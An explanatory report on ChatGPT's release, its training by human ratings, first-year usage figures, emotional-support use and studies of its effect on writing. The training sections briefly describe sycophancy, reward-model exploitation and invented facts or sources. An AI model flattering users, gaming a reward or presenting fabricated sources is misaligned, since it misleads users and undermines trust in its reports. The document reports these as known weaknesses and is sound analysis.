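# ChatGPT for writing, learning and emotional support: its first-year uptake and the safety questions each use raises

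## What was ChatGPT when it was released?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that holds a conversation in writing. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released it on the web on 30 November 2022. A user typed a question or request, got a reply in ordinary prose within seconds, and could then ask for changes, object, or change the subject. Within a year people were using it to draft letters and essays, to study, and to talk about their troubles, though OpenAI had not designed it specifically for any of these uses.

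### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT generates its replies with a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The program picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes roughly 400 rounds. Because the choice of token is partly random, the same question can produce different answers.

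The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model. They run it over vast amounts of publicly available text and other data, as OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* describes, and adjust the parameters slightly each time a prediction is off. A model that predicts well has picked up grammar, style and many facts, but the training procedure doesn't look up facts or record where they came from.

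A model with only this training is a poor assistant because it only continues documents. Given a request for help with a cover letter, it might produce three more requests like those posted on a careers forum. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They developed a remedy at OpenAI that the company later used for ChatGPT.

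### Training on human ratings

They started from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and hired about 40 contractors. The work then went in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote out good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
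3. The first model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm shifted the first model's parameters towards answers that score well. A penalty held it close to the version from step 1, since a model that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's errors.

The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. So the model learns to produce answers a rater would like, and whether an answer is true affects its score only as far as raters notice and care.

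The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, produced a model called InstructGPT, which raters preferred to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred even a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the text supplied, the share of outputs with made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that rater preference was an imprecise measure. Raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time and had to infer what the people who wrote the prompts had wanted. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the team put helpfulness first during training and reversed the order only for the final evaluation.

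OpenAI (2022) explained in its release post that it applied the same method to dialogue for ChatGPT. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies. ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. According to The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice*, OpenAI also hired hundreds of people in the months before release to use an early version and suggest precise improvements.

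A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives examples ranging from wrong dates to fabricated quotations and studies. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is misleading or against their interests. Training a model on ratings can encourage sycophancy, because raters may well prefer replies that agree with them.

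### The release and its stated limits

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and said the purpose was to collect feedback and learn about the program's strengths and weaknesses. According to reporting from The Atlantic, quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2023), many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that it had launched. Some who did know bet on how many users it would have in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached one million in five days.

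Critics writing in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, judged ChatGPT not particularly more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3 and found the same kinds of mistakes. The main change was access, since anyone with a browser could now get fluent prose on almost any subject, in whatever style they asked for. In mid-December, OpenAI altered the program so that it would refuse fewer questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022).

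At release, ChatGPT lacked several features that users in 2026 take for granted. It had no web search, which is now on by default. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, a help page on the GPT-3.5 version, said that it had no connection to the internet and limited knowledge of events after 2021. Replies came without sources, and if a user asked for references, the model generated them token by token, like any other text, without looking them up. Each new chat started with no memory of earlier ones, and in mid-December users were still waiting for a way to reopen old conversations.

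OpenAI did not check users' ages. By March 2023 its *Terms of Use* (2023) required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18. That month the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, found that no mechanism enforced the age limit, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April the Garante ordered OpenAI to add an age gate to the sign-up page immediately and to plan a proper verification system for the end of September.

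OpenAI did not hide the program's weaknesses. The release post set out five:

- ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and OpenAI expected this to be hard to fix.
- A small change in the wording of a question could turn a profession of ignorance into a correct answer.
- It was wordy, partly because the trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.
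- It usually guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous request when it should have asked.
- It would sometimes comply with harmful requests or show bias, and the separate filter for unsafe content would miss some cases and wrongly catch others.

The third item is a small, harmless example of the problem with ratings. People preferred answers that looked thorough, so the model learned to write long ones. An example in the same post shows roughly how far the training had progressed. When asked about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT answered as if it had happened, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 before describing a hypothetical visit.

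For the rest, OpenAI relied on its users. It asked them to report harmful outputs, particularly ones that might come up in ordinary use, and offered up to $500 in credits through a feedback contest. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told a columnist in Deccan Herald's *ChatGPT has a devastating sense of humour* that OpenAI watched how people used and misused the program and altered it quickly where harm was evident. This can work for harms that are visible in a single reply, but it works less well when a student hands in good essays and learns little, because neither the student nor OpenAI sees anything to report.

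### What people used before

Software for all three uses already existed, but the programs for writing and learning would not write an essay for the user. Grammar checkers marked likely errors in a finished text for the writer to correct or ignore. Tutoring systems set problems from a fixed course, checked the steps of a student's solution and used the results to choose a hint or the next exercise.

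Conversational programs long predate ChatGPT. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The program scans a sentence for keywords, splits the sentence using a rule attached to the highest-ranking keyword, and rearranges the pieces into a reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). One rule turns any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X?" If the program finds no keyword, it prints a content-free remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

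ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant of them. If a patient describes a boat trip and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the remark has a purpose. Weizenbaum saw that the user was supplying both the understanding and the background knowledge. People still wanted to be alone with the program so that they could confide in it, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, not a chatbot or a source of comfort, and the program spread without any action on his part.

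Woebot, a therapy app from the 2010s, was designed to help its users. In chats of a few minutes a day, it delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question distorted thoughts. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, described its core as a decision tree in which the app asked about mood and the answer determined which prepared branch came next. On the first day it told users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure" self-help book than to a person, and that it could not replace therapy. For their study, the researchers added safeguards, which are product features meant to prevent harm. Participants who reported suicidal thoughts or self-harm automatically received helpline numbers.

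About 100,000 adults registered for the therapy chatbot between November 2019 and April 2020, according to *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*. Researchers were still testing it when ChatGPT arrived. *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*, a pilot trial from November 2022, compared a version for teenagers against a waiting list. The app is no longer on the market, according to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*.

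### Why it matters that nobody had tested it

Woebot is a purpose-built tool, meaning its makers designed and tested it for one use. A purpose-built tool can contain a language model, but its makers, unlike those of a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, know why people are using it. They can decide in advance what counts as success, which situations are dangerous and how the program should respond to them, and then test whether it works. The Woebot study used the same decision tree for every participant throughout, so its result applied to one fixed product.

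People could use ChatGPT for a cover letter, a chemistry problem or comfort on a bad night, and OpenAI changed the model within weeks of launch. OpenAI's release post reports no test of the program as a writing aid, a tutor or a source of emotional support. The closest evaluation was the one for InstructGPT. It is relevant to writing, because nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text and raters liked the results, but it has little relevance to learning or emotional support. A rater can tell whether an explanation reads well, but not whether a student will remember it in a month, and a comforting reply may please someone without helping them.

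To find that out, researchers need to know what would have happened without the chatbot. People who choose to use one may differ from those who don't, and low moods often lift by themselves. A randomised trial deals with both problems by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the condition.

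In such a trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomly assigned 70 students who reported symptoms of depression and anxiety, 34 to Woebot and 36 to an electronic book about depression. After two to three weeks, the Woebot group averaged 11.14 on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, and the book group averaged 13.67. Whether this gap of 2.53 points is large depends on the standard deviation, which measures how much scores usually vary within a group. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives an effect size that researchers can compare across different tests. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported an effect size of 0.44, which implies a standard deviation of nearly six points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Woebot user ended up less depressed than about 67% of the book group.

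The Woebot trial had weaknesses that its effect size does not reflect. It was short and small, the participants knew which condition they were in, and Woebot's own company took part in the research. In the book group, 31% dropped out before the second questionnaire, against 9% of the Woebot group. The two groups finished with similar levels of anxiety. Effect sizes also depend on the comparison group. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, includes a pilot trial of a chatbot with an effect on depression of 0.98, more than twice Woebot's, but the people in its comparison group were on a waiting list and had not been given a book.

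## How many people used it in the first year, and for what?

OpenAI published few user counts during ChatGPT's first year, and most of the growth figures in the press were outside estimates of web traffic. Neither measured what people used ChatGPT for. Researchers have studied that through surveys, collections of real conversations and Reddit posts, and have reached rather different answers.

### From launch to 100 million a week

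ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million by the end of January 2023. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that UBS used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates how many people visit websites. *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (ITIF, 2023), a note from a Washington think tank, reported that UBS estimated 57 million users for December 2022. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years.

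Similarweb's series mostly counts visits, so a person who opened the site ten times in a month adds ten to the total. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Starts to Bounce Back in US as School Year Resumes* reports 266 million visits in December 2022, more than double that in January, and a peak of 1.8 billion in May 2023. By August the total had fallen to 1.43 billion. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT traffic slips again for third month in a row* (2023) put the number of separate visitors that month at about 180 million, or about eight visits each. Similarweb models these figures with a proprietary method that outsiders can't check, and website visits leave out people who used the phone app.

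On 6 November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's first developer conference that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*). The UBS figure from ten months earlier was also 100 million, but it was for monthly users. Someone who opens the program once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four, so the November figure implies that the number of users had grown. The size of the increase depends on how often occasional users came back.

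### Did students cause the summer fall?

Similarweb's *ChatGPT Traffic Declines for Second Month* (2023) reports that worldwide visits to ChatGPT fell by 9.7% in June 2023 and 9.6% in July. They fell by another 3.2% in August. A popular explanation was that students were on holiday. If that accounted for most of the fall, homework must have been a large part of ChatGPT's use.

There is some support for the idea that ChatGPT use fell because students were on summer break. In the United States, traffic dropped 10% in May, 15% in June and 4% in July, then rose by less than 1% in August as schools reopened. The share of American users aged 18 to 24 fell from nearly 30% in April to less than 27% in July. IBKR Campus' *ChatGPT's One-Year Anniversary* (2023) lists among its references a Similarweb post, published by 30 October, titled "ChatGPT Recovers to Near-Peak Levels".

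But a rough calculation from the age shares suggests that students played a limited role. Suppose American traffic in April was 100 visits, 30 of them from people aged 18 to 24. After the three monthly falls, about 73 visits remain, and 27% of those, or about 20, come from the younger group. That group has made about 10 fewer visits. The rest of the fall, roughly three fifths, came from people aged 25 and over, most of whom were not students. The calculation assumes that all age groups visit equally often, and it leaves out schoolchildren because Similarweb doesn't track anyone under 18.

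Novelty was probably wearing off as well. The average time people spent on the site fell every month, from 8.7 minutes in March to 7 in August, so the decline began well before the holidays. In *The ChatGPT Surge*, Loukides (2023) reports that "ChatGPT" fell from the sixth most common search on O'Reilly's learning platform in May to the eighth in June and the nineteenth in July. School holidays are unlikely to explain that drop, because the platform's other popular searches are for programming languages and software tools.

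The troubles of Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, are weaker evidence of student use of ChatGPT than they seemed at the time. Chegg acknowledged that students were turning to ChatGPT, and traffic to its site was 16.8% lower in May 2023 than a year earlier. But traffic had already fallen 19.1% in the year to May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

Many students used ChatGPT for homework. Fortune (2023) quoted Sam Gilbert's analysis of what Americans typed into Google along with the program's name. Job applications came first, with searches such as "chatgpt resume" and "chatgpt cover letter". Homework came second, with computer code at about the same level. These searches show interest in a use, which is not quite the same as using ChatGPT for it.

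### What American adults told Pew

The best surveys from the first year come from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so people who don't use new technology have a fair chance of being included. Pew's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that 58% of US adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had used it, based on a March 2023 survey of 10,701 adults. Pew's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) reported that only 18% had used it by July, based on a survey of 5,057 adults, even though the press was describing it as the fastest-growing application in history.

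Pew reported many results as shares of people who had heard of ChatGPT, which makes each use look more common than it was in the whole population. Readers can compare the shares for both groups in the full March results (Pew Research Center, 2023).

| Use of ChatGPT | March, all adults | March, adults who had heard of it | July, adults who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 14% | about 24% | 24% |
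| Entertainment | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Learning something | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| Tasks at work | 5% | 12% of those with a job | 16% of those with a job |

The 24% for March is 14 divided by 58. People who had heard of ChatGPT were about as likely to have tried it in March as in July, which suggests that the number of users grew mainly because more people had heard of it. The comparison is slightly inexact because Pew's March figure covers only people who named one of the three uses in the table. Use for entertainment stayed level while use for learning and work rose, as one would expect if people first played with ChatGPT and then found practical uses for it.

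Age made the largest difference. In July, about four in ten adults under 30 who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, compared with 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 5% of those 65 and over. Among people who had heard of it, 30% of those under 30 and 11% of those over 50 had used it to learn something. People with more education were more likely to have heard of ChatGPT and, if they had, more likely to have used it. In March, 79% of people with a postgraduate degree had heard of it, compared with 41% of those who had not gone beyond high school. In July, among people who had heard of it, 26% of those with postgraduate education had used it to learn something, compared with 13% of those with a high school diploma or less.

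Pew found that 29% of American men who had heard of ChatGPT had tried it, compared with 19% of women. If equal numbers of men and women had heard of it, about 60% of American users would have been men. The gap appears wider in OpenAI's own records. Economists from the company and from Harvard classified users by whether their first names were typically male or female, and in early 2023 roughly 80% of weekly users had male names, according to Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025). The two figures can both be right, because Pew counted Americans who had ever tried ChatGPT, while the economists counted people worldwide who had used it that week, which gives regular users more weight. The gap later closed; OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put the share of female names at 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025.

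Pew's three categories are broad. "To learn something new" covers both studying for a chemistry course and asking how to prune roses. Pew did not ask about emotional support in 2023, so it has no first-year figure for that use.

### What people typed

Conversation logs can fill in some of this detail. The largest public collection from the period is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which recorded conversations with two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. Anyone could use them if they agreed to have their conversations recorded and published. The first release holds just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. It covers 9 April 2023 to the end of April 2024, so it misses ChatGPT's first four months and includes five months after its first year.

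The researchers ran an automatic classifier on a sample of 1,000 conversations. Of the opening requests in English, it put 61.9% under "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% under analysis and explanation, 6.7% under coding, 6.3% under factual questions and 6.1% under mathematics. The Washington Post later sorted WildChat conversations by purpose and classed 21% as creative writing and role-play and 18% as homework help. The two results can differ so much because a request for an essay on *Macbeth*, for example, counts as writing when sorted by the kind of text the user wants and as homework when sorted by the reason for wanting it.

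Neither set of percentages reliably describes ChatGPT's users. WildChat required no account and included GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI charged its own customers to use. More than a quarter of WildChat's users were in Russia or China, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. Anonymity also attracted sexual and other toxic messages. Automatic filters flagged about one in ten user messages as toxic, and most of those caught by OpenAI's filter were sexual. People with something private to discuss may have stayed away because they knew strangers could read it.

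Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoided that last problem by asking for conversations after they had taken place, so participants wrote their early messages without knowing that a researcher would see them. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The researchers paid 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries to request their histories from OpenAI and donate them. The collection, InVivoGPT, has about 825,000 exchanges, each a message and its reply, from December 2022 to January 2026.

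Across the whole period, the most common topics were health (10.1% of conversations), finance (9.4%), role-play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). The changes over time are more relevant to the first year. The researchers compared conversations on GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at its release, with those on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. With GPT-4o, the shares of conversations about programming and job searches were each 52% lower, and the share about mathematics was 36% lower. The share about health was 33% higher, the share about mental health was 19% higher, and the share involving role-play had nearly tripled. These are relative changes, so a 19% rise would take a topic from 5% of conversations to about 6%.

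Early use in this group leaned more towards code, sums and job applications, which fits the Google searches of June 2023. But the group is small and unusual. Participants needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so nobody who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and gave it up could take part. GPT-4o sorted the conversations by topic, and its labels matched those of the human annotators on 70% of a test sample.

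OpenAI holds the records that could show what people used ChatGPT for in its first year, but has so far opened them only for a later period. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks the number of users from launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults were using the program. Its analysis of topics covers only messages from May 2024 to June 2025, sent on OpenAI's free and paid plans for individuals. A language model sorted these messages, with no human reading them, and placed nearly 80% under practical guidance, seeking information or writing.

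Those shares are not a reliable guide to 2023, because they changed quickly even within the period studied. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages between July 2024 and July 2025, the Harvard Gazette reported, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%.

### When emotional use began to grow

In OpenAI's study, 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional matters. The first-year share was probably no higher, because the two studies that go back to ChatGPT's launch both found that this kind of use grew after May 2024.

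Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each exchange by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. The share of participants with at least one companion exchange in a given month rose from about 40% around the time GPT-4o came out to nearly 70% by the middle of 2025. Companion exchanges rose from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's total, so they remained a minor use even among people who used ChatGPT heavily. Role-play made up 43.3% of companion exchanges and mental health 24.3%, so a companion exchange isn't necessarily a request for emotional support.

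The other study looked at Reddit. A forum called r/ChatGPT opened there the day after the program's release, and Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, collected 137,154 posts from its first three years. They did not start with a list of topics to look for. The analysis went roughly like this:

1. A language model turned each post into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts about similar things get similar numbers.
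2. A second program, a sparse autoencoder, searched those numbers for 128 recurring features. It had to describe each post with only four of them, which pushes the features towards distinct, recognisable themes.
3. A language model put each feature into words, such as "emotional support or therapy", and then marked every post as having it or not. The researchers dropped features that were too vague or too rare, along with those about images or product launches, and kept 86.
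4. For each feature they worked out the daily share of posts, smoothed it over 30 days and fitted a line made of straight pieces. The line could bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases.
5. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the posts and kept a bend only if it turned up in at least half of them.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise more steeply on 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o came out. Both had appeared at a low level since at least March 2023. Over the three years, 2,253 posts concerned therapy and 2,926 attachment or companionship, with only 364 in both groups, which comes to about 3.5% of the total. People writing about therapy used words like "trauma" and "anxiety", while people writing about companionship used "personality" and "friend".

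The date is approximate. The trend line could change direction only on release days, so a change that began some weeks earlier or later would still be dated to one of them. OpenAI also introduced a memory feature in April 2024 and a more natural voice mode that July, and the researchers do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the rise. But the donated conversations, which come from different people and a different method, also show an upturn at about the same time.

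Posts about ChatGPT are an imperfect measure of how people used it, because people tend to share what is new or what stirs them. Posts about programming became less frequent over the three years, but that alone doesn't show that fewer people were coding with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues suggest that coding with it had become routine, or that programmers had moved to specialist forums. Similarly, a rise in posts about therapy could mean that more people were using ChatGPT for it, or that those who did felt more strongly about it or were less embarrassed to say so.

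When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, in August 2025, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 complaint posts on the forum in a week. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved some emotional tie to the program, about sixteen times the share of emotional messages in OpenAI's study. Dai and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that emotional use mattered a great deal to the people concerned, even though it made up little of the traffic. I think that is fair, but people who are upset post more, so we can't use the forum to estimate how many there were.

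### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement between estimates arises because some count people and others count messages. Suppose ten people each send ChatGPT 100 messages a month. Two of them each write ten messages about a break-up, and the rest are about work or cooking. A pollster who asks the ten whether they use it for emotional support will correctly report 20%, while a researcher who counts the messages in the logs will find 20 in 1,000 and correctly report 2%.

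In a questionnaire, 45% of InVivoGPT's 300 donors named medical advice as one of their main uses, while health in general accounted for 10.1% of their conversations.

Surveys also depend on people's honesty and memory. Chatterji and colleagues warn that self-reported AI use is likely to be biased, and Karnam and colleagues cite research suggesting that people play down their use because they expect others to disapprove. Logs avoid that problem, but they come only from people who agreed to share them, and software has to infer why each message was written. A worried question about a rash could be classified as health or emotional support. This ambiguity may partly explain why mental health was the topic of 5.7% of the donated conversations, three times the share of emotional messages in OpenAI's much larger sample. The donors were also heavier users than most, and the researchers classified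 whole conversations, while OpenAI's team classified single messages.

A small share of a very large total can still be a great many messages. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University. The emotional part of that is

2,500,000,000 × 0.019 = 47,500,000,

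or about 48 million messages a day. The number of people behind them is unknown. If each sent one such message a day it would be 48 million people, and if each sent ten it would be just under 5 million. For the same reason, a safeguard that failed in one emotional message out of 10,000 would fail nearly 5,000 times a day.

The total had also grown, from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 700 million by July 2025. Deming (2026), in *I Read the AI Usage Reports*, put the number at roughly 900 million. Even if the emotional share had stayed the same, several times as many people would have been using ChatGPT for emotional support.

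### American adults in 2025 and 2026

All the uses of ChatGPT that Pew Research Center measured in 2023 had grown by early 2025, according to its *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025). The share of American adults who had used it to learn something rose from 8% to 26% in two years, and the share who had used it for entertainment doubled from 11% to 22%. Among employed adults, the share who had used it for work rose from 8% in March 2023 to 28%. Learning had overtaken entertainment, continuing a shift that was just visible in the summer of 2023.

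Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that about half of adults used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, compared with 18% in July 2023. The size of the increase is approximate because Pew had changed the wording of the question. The survey was also the first in the series to give a figure for emotional support. One adult in ten used a chatbot for this, or about one in five chatbot users.

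Younger adults were much more likely to say they got emotional support from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports shares of 20% for ages 18 to 29, 13% for ages 30 to 49, 4% for ages 50 to 64 and 2% for ages 65 and over. Far fewer said they used a chatbot for companionship, even in the youngest group, where 7% did.

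## Does ChatGPT help people write, and what does it do to writing?

ChatGPT helps people write ordinary professional texts faster, and readers usually rate the results at least as highly as texts people write alone. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial from early 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. Researchers have since tested that result and studied how writing in general changes when many people use the same few programs.

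### The first trial

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online. They were managers, marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resources staff. Each did two 20-to-30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, the researchers told a random half to sign up for ChatGPT and said they could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for technical documents, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something.

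Three experienced people from the participants' occupations graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Their grades correlated at only 0.44, so "quality" here means an average of rather different opinions. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for good grades, which gave them a reason to write carefully.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group about 11 minutes less, a saving of 40%. The average grade was 3.80 in the control group and 4.53 in the ChatGPT group, which Noy and Zhang report as an 18% rise in quality, or 0.45 standard deviations. These results probably understate how much using ChatGPT affects speed and quality, since a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and 10–20% of the control group did.

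ChatGPT helped weaker writers most. People with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points and saved about ten minutes, while people with high grades kept their high grades and saved about as much time. In the control group, people who scored one point higher on the first task scored 0.41 points higher on the second, on average. With ChatGPT, that difference was 0.14 points.

The likely reason is that most people handed in ChatGPT's text. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text. People who edited longer didn't get better grades, and the group's texts scored no higher than raw ChatGPT answers the researchers had also given to the graders. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this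 "passive pasting" and suggests it explains much of the levelling in simple writing tasks. So the trial is better evidence that ChatGPT could outwrite the average participant than that it improved anyone's own writing.

Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it in their job in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. About a third of those who weren't using it said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

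Nobody checked the texts for accuracy. The tasks didn't call for precise facts, and Noy and Zhang explain that checking every claim in open-ended research tasks would have exceeded their budget. A press release with an invented figure could therefore earn a high grade, and ChatGPT does invent facts and sources. Checking for these errors at work would use up some of the 11 minutes saved, and Noy and Zhang expected the real savings to be somewhat smaller than in their experiment.

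### What later studies add

In the trials covered by the 2025 review, language models reliably sped up writing but didn't always improve it. The time saved varies widely. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people with an AI assistant wrote for an average of 18.6 minutes, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes for people without one. The paper suggests the saving was small because participants were rewarded for originality or technical quality, which gave them less reason to rush, and because reading and revising the suggestions took time. The rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Noy and Zhang also paid for quality and found the same saving when they raised the bonus for top grades. A more plausible explanation is that most of Noy and Zhang's participants pasted in a finished text and did little else.

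In the largest recent test of quality, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph giving their opinion on each of three political propositions. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote a second version from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but did so only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs had involved AI, rated the AI versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale. The second rating measures how informative a paragraph seems, so an invented statistic could raise it.

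Outside experiments, it is harder to separate ChatGPT's effect from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compared social and behavioural scientists whose papers began to show typical AI vocabulary after ChatGPT's release with similar colleagues whose papers didn't. The first group published more, and the gap grew over time, but they did not generally publish in better journals. The most ambitious researchers may have been the first to take up AI, in which case they would have pulled ahead anyway.

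### How much text comes from language models?

It is hard to tell whether a language model wrote a particular document, but easier to estimate the machine-written share of a large collection. Language models use some words more often than people do. If one of those words becomes more common in, say, press releases after 2022, researchers can use the size of the increase to estimate roughly how much of the text came from a model.

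Suppose a word appears in 2% of sentences written by people and in 10% of sentences written by a model. A collection of unknown origin has it in 4% of its sentences. That 4% is a weighted average of the other two figures, and the weight is the machine-written share:

share = (observed frequency − human frequency) / (machine frequency − human frequency)

= (4% − 2%) / (10% − 2%) = 25%.

As a check, suppose a model wrote 250 of 1,000 sentences. The word appears in 25 of the model's sentences and 15 of the 750 human ones, which makes 40 in all, or 4%. This calculation can't be used to identify which 250 sentences the model wrote.

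Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated the share of machine-written text that best fitted the frequencies of many words at once. They took the human frequencies from texts written before ChatGPT and the machine frequencies from texts they had an OpenAI model generate. When they tested the method on mixtures whose true share they knew, its estimates for complaints and press releases were 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points too high.

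| Type of text | Estimated machine-written share in 2023 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September 2024) |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |
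| LinkedIn job advertisements from small firms | 6–10% (July) | level or slightly lower (October 2023) |

The rise began a few months after ChatGPT's release and had mostly levelled off by the end of 2023. Across firms of all sizes, models wrote only about 3–4% of the text in job advertisements, but the share reached 10–15% for some kinds of job at small firms founded after 2015. The share was slightly higher in complaints from areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in those from areas with more (17.4%). That would fit with weaker writers having more to gain, though area figures are weak evidence about the individuals who complained.

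*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year.

Visokay and colleagues started with detectors, programs that judge single texts, and corrected the totals for the detectors' errors. The formula above shows the idea if "flagged by the detector" replaces "contains the word". The human frequency is then the false positive rate, the share of human-written pages that the detector wrongly flags. The machine frequency is the share of machine-written pages that it correctly flags, which is one minus the false negative rate. Their full statistical model builds on this principle,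 with error rates that vary by language and type of site.

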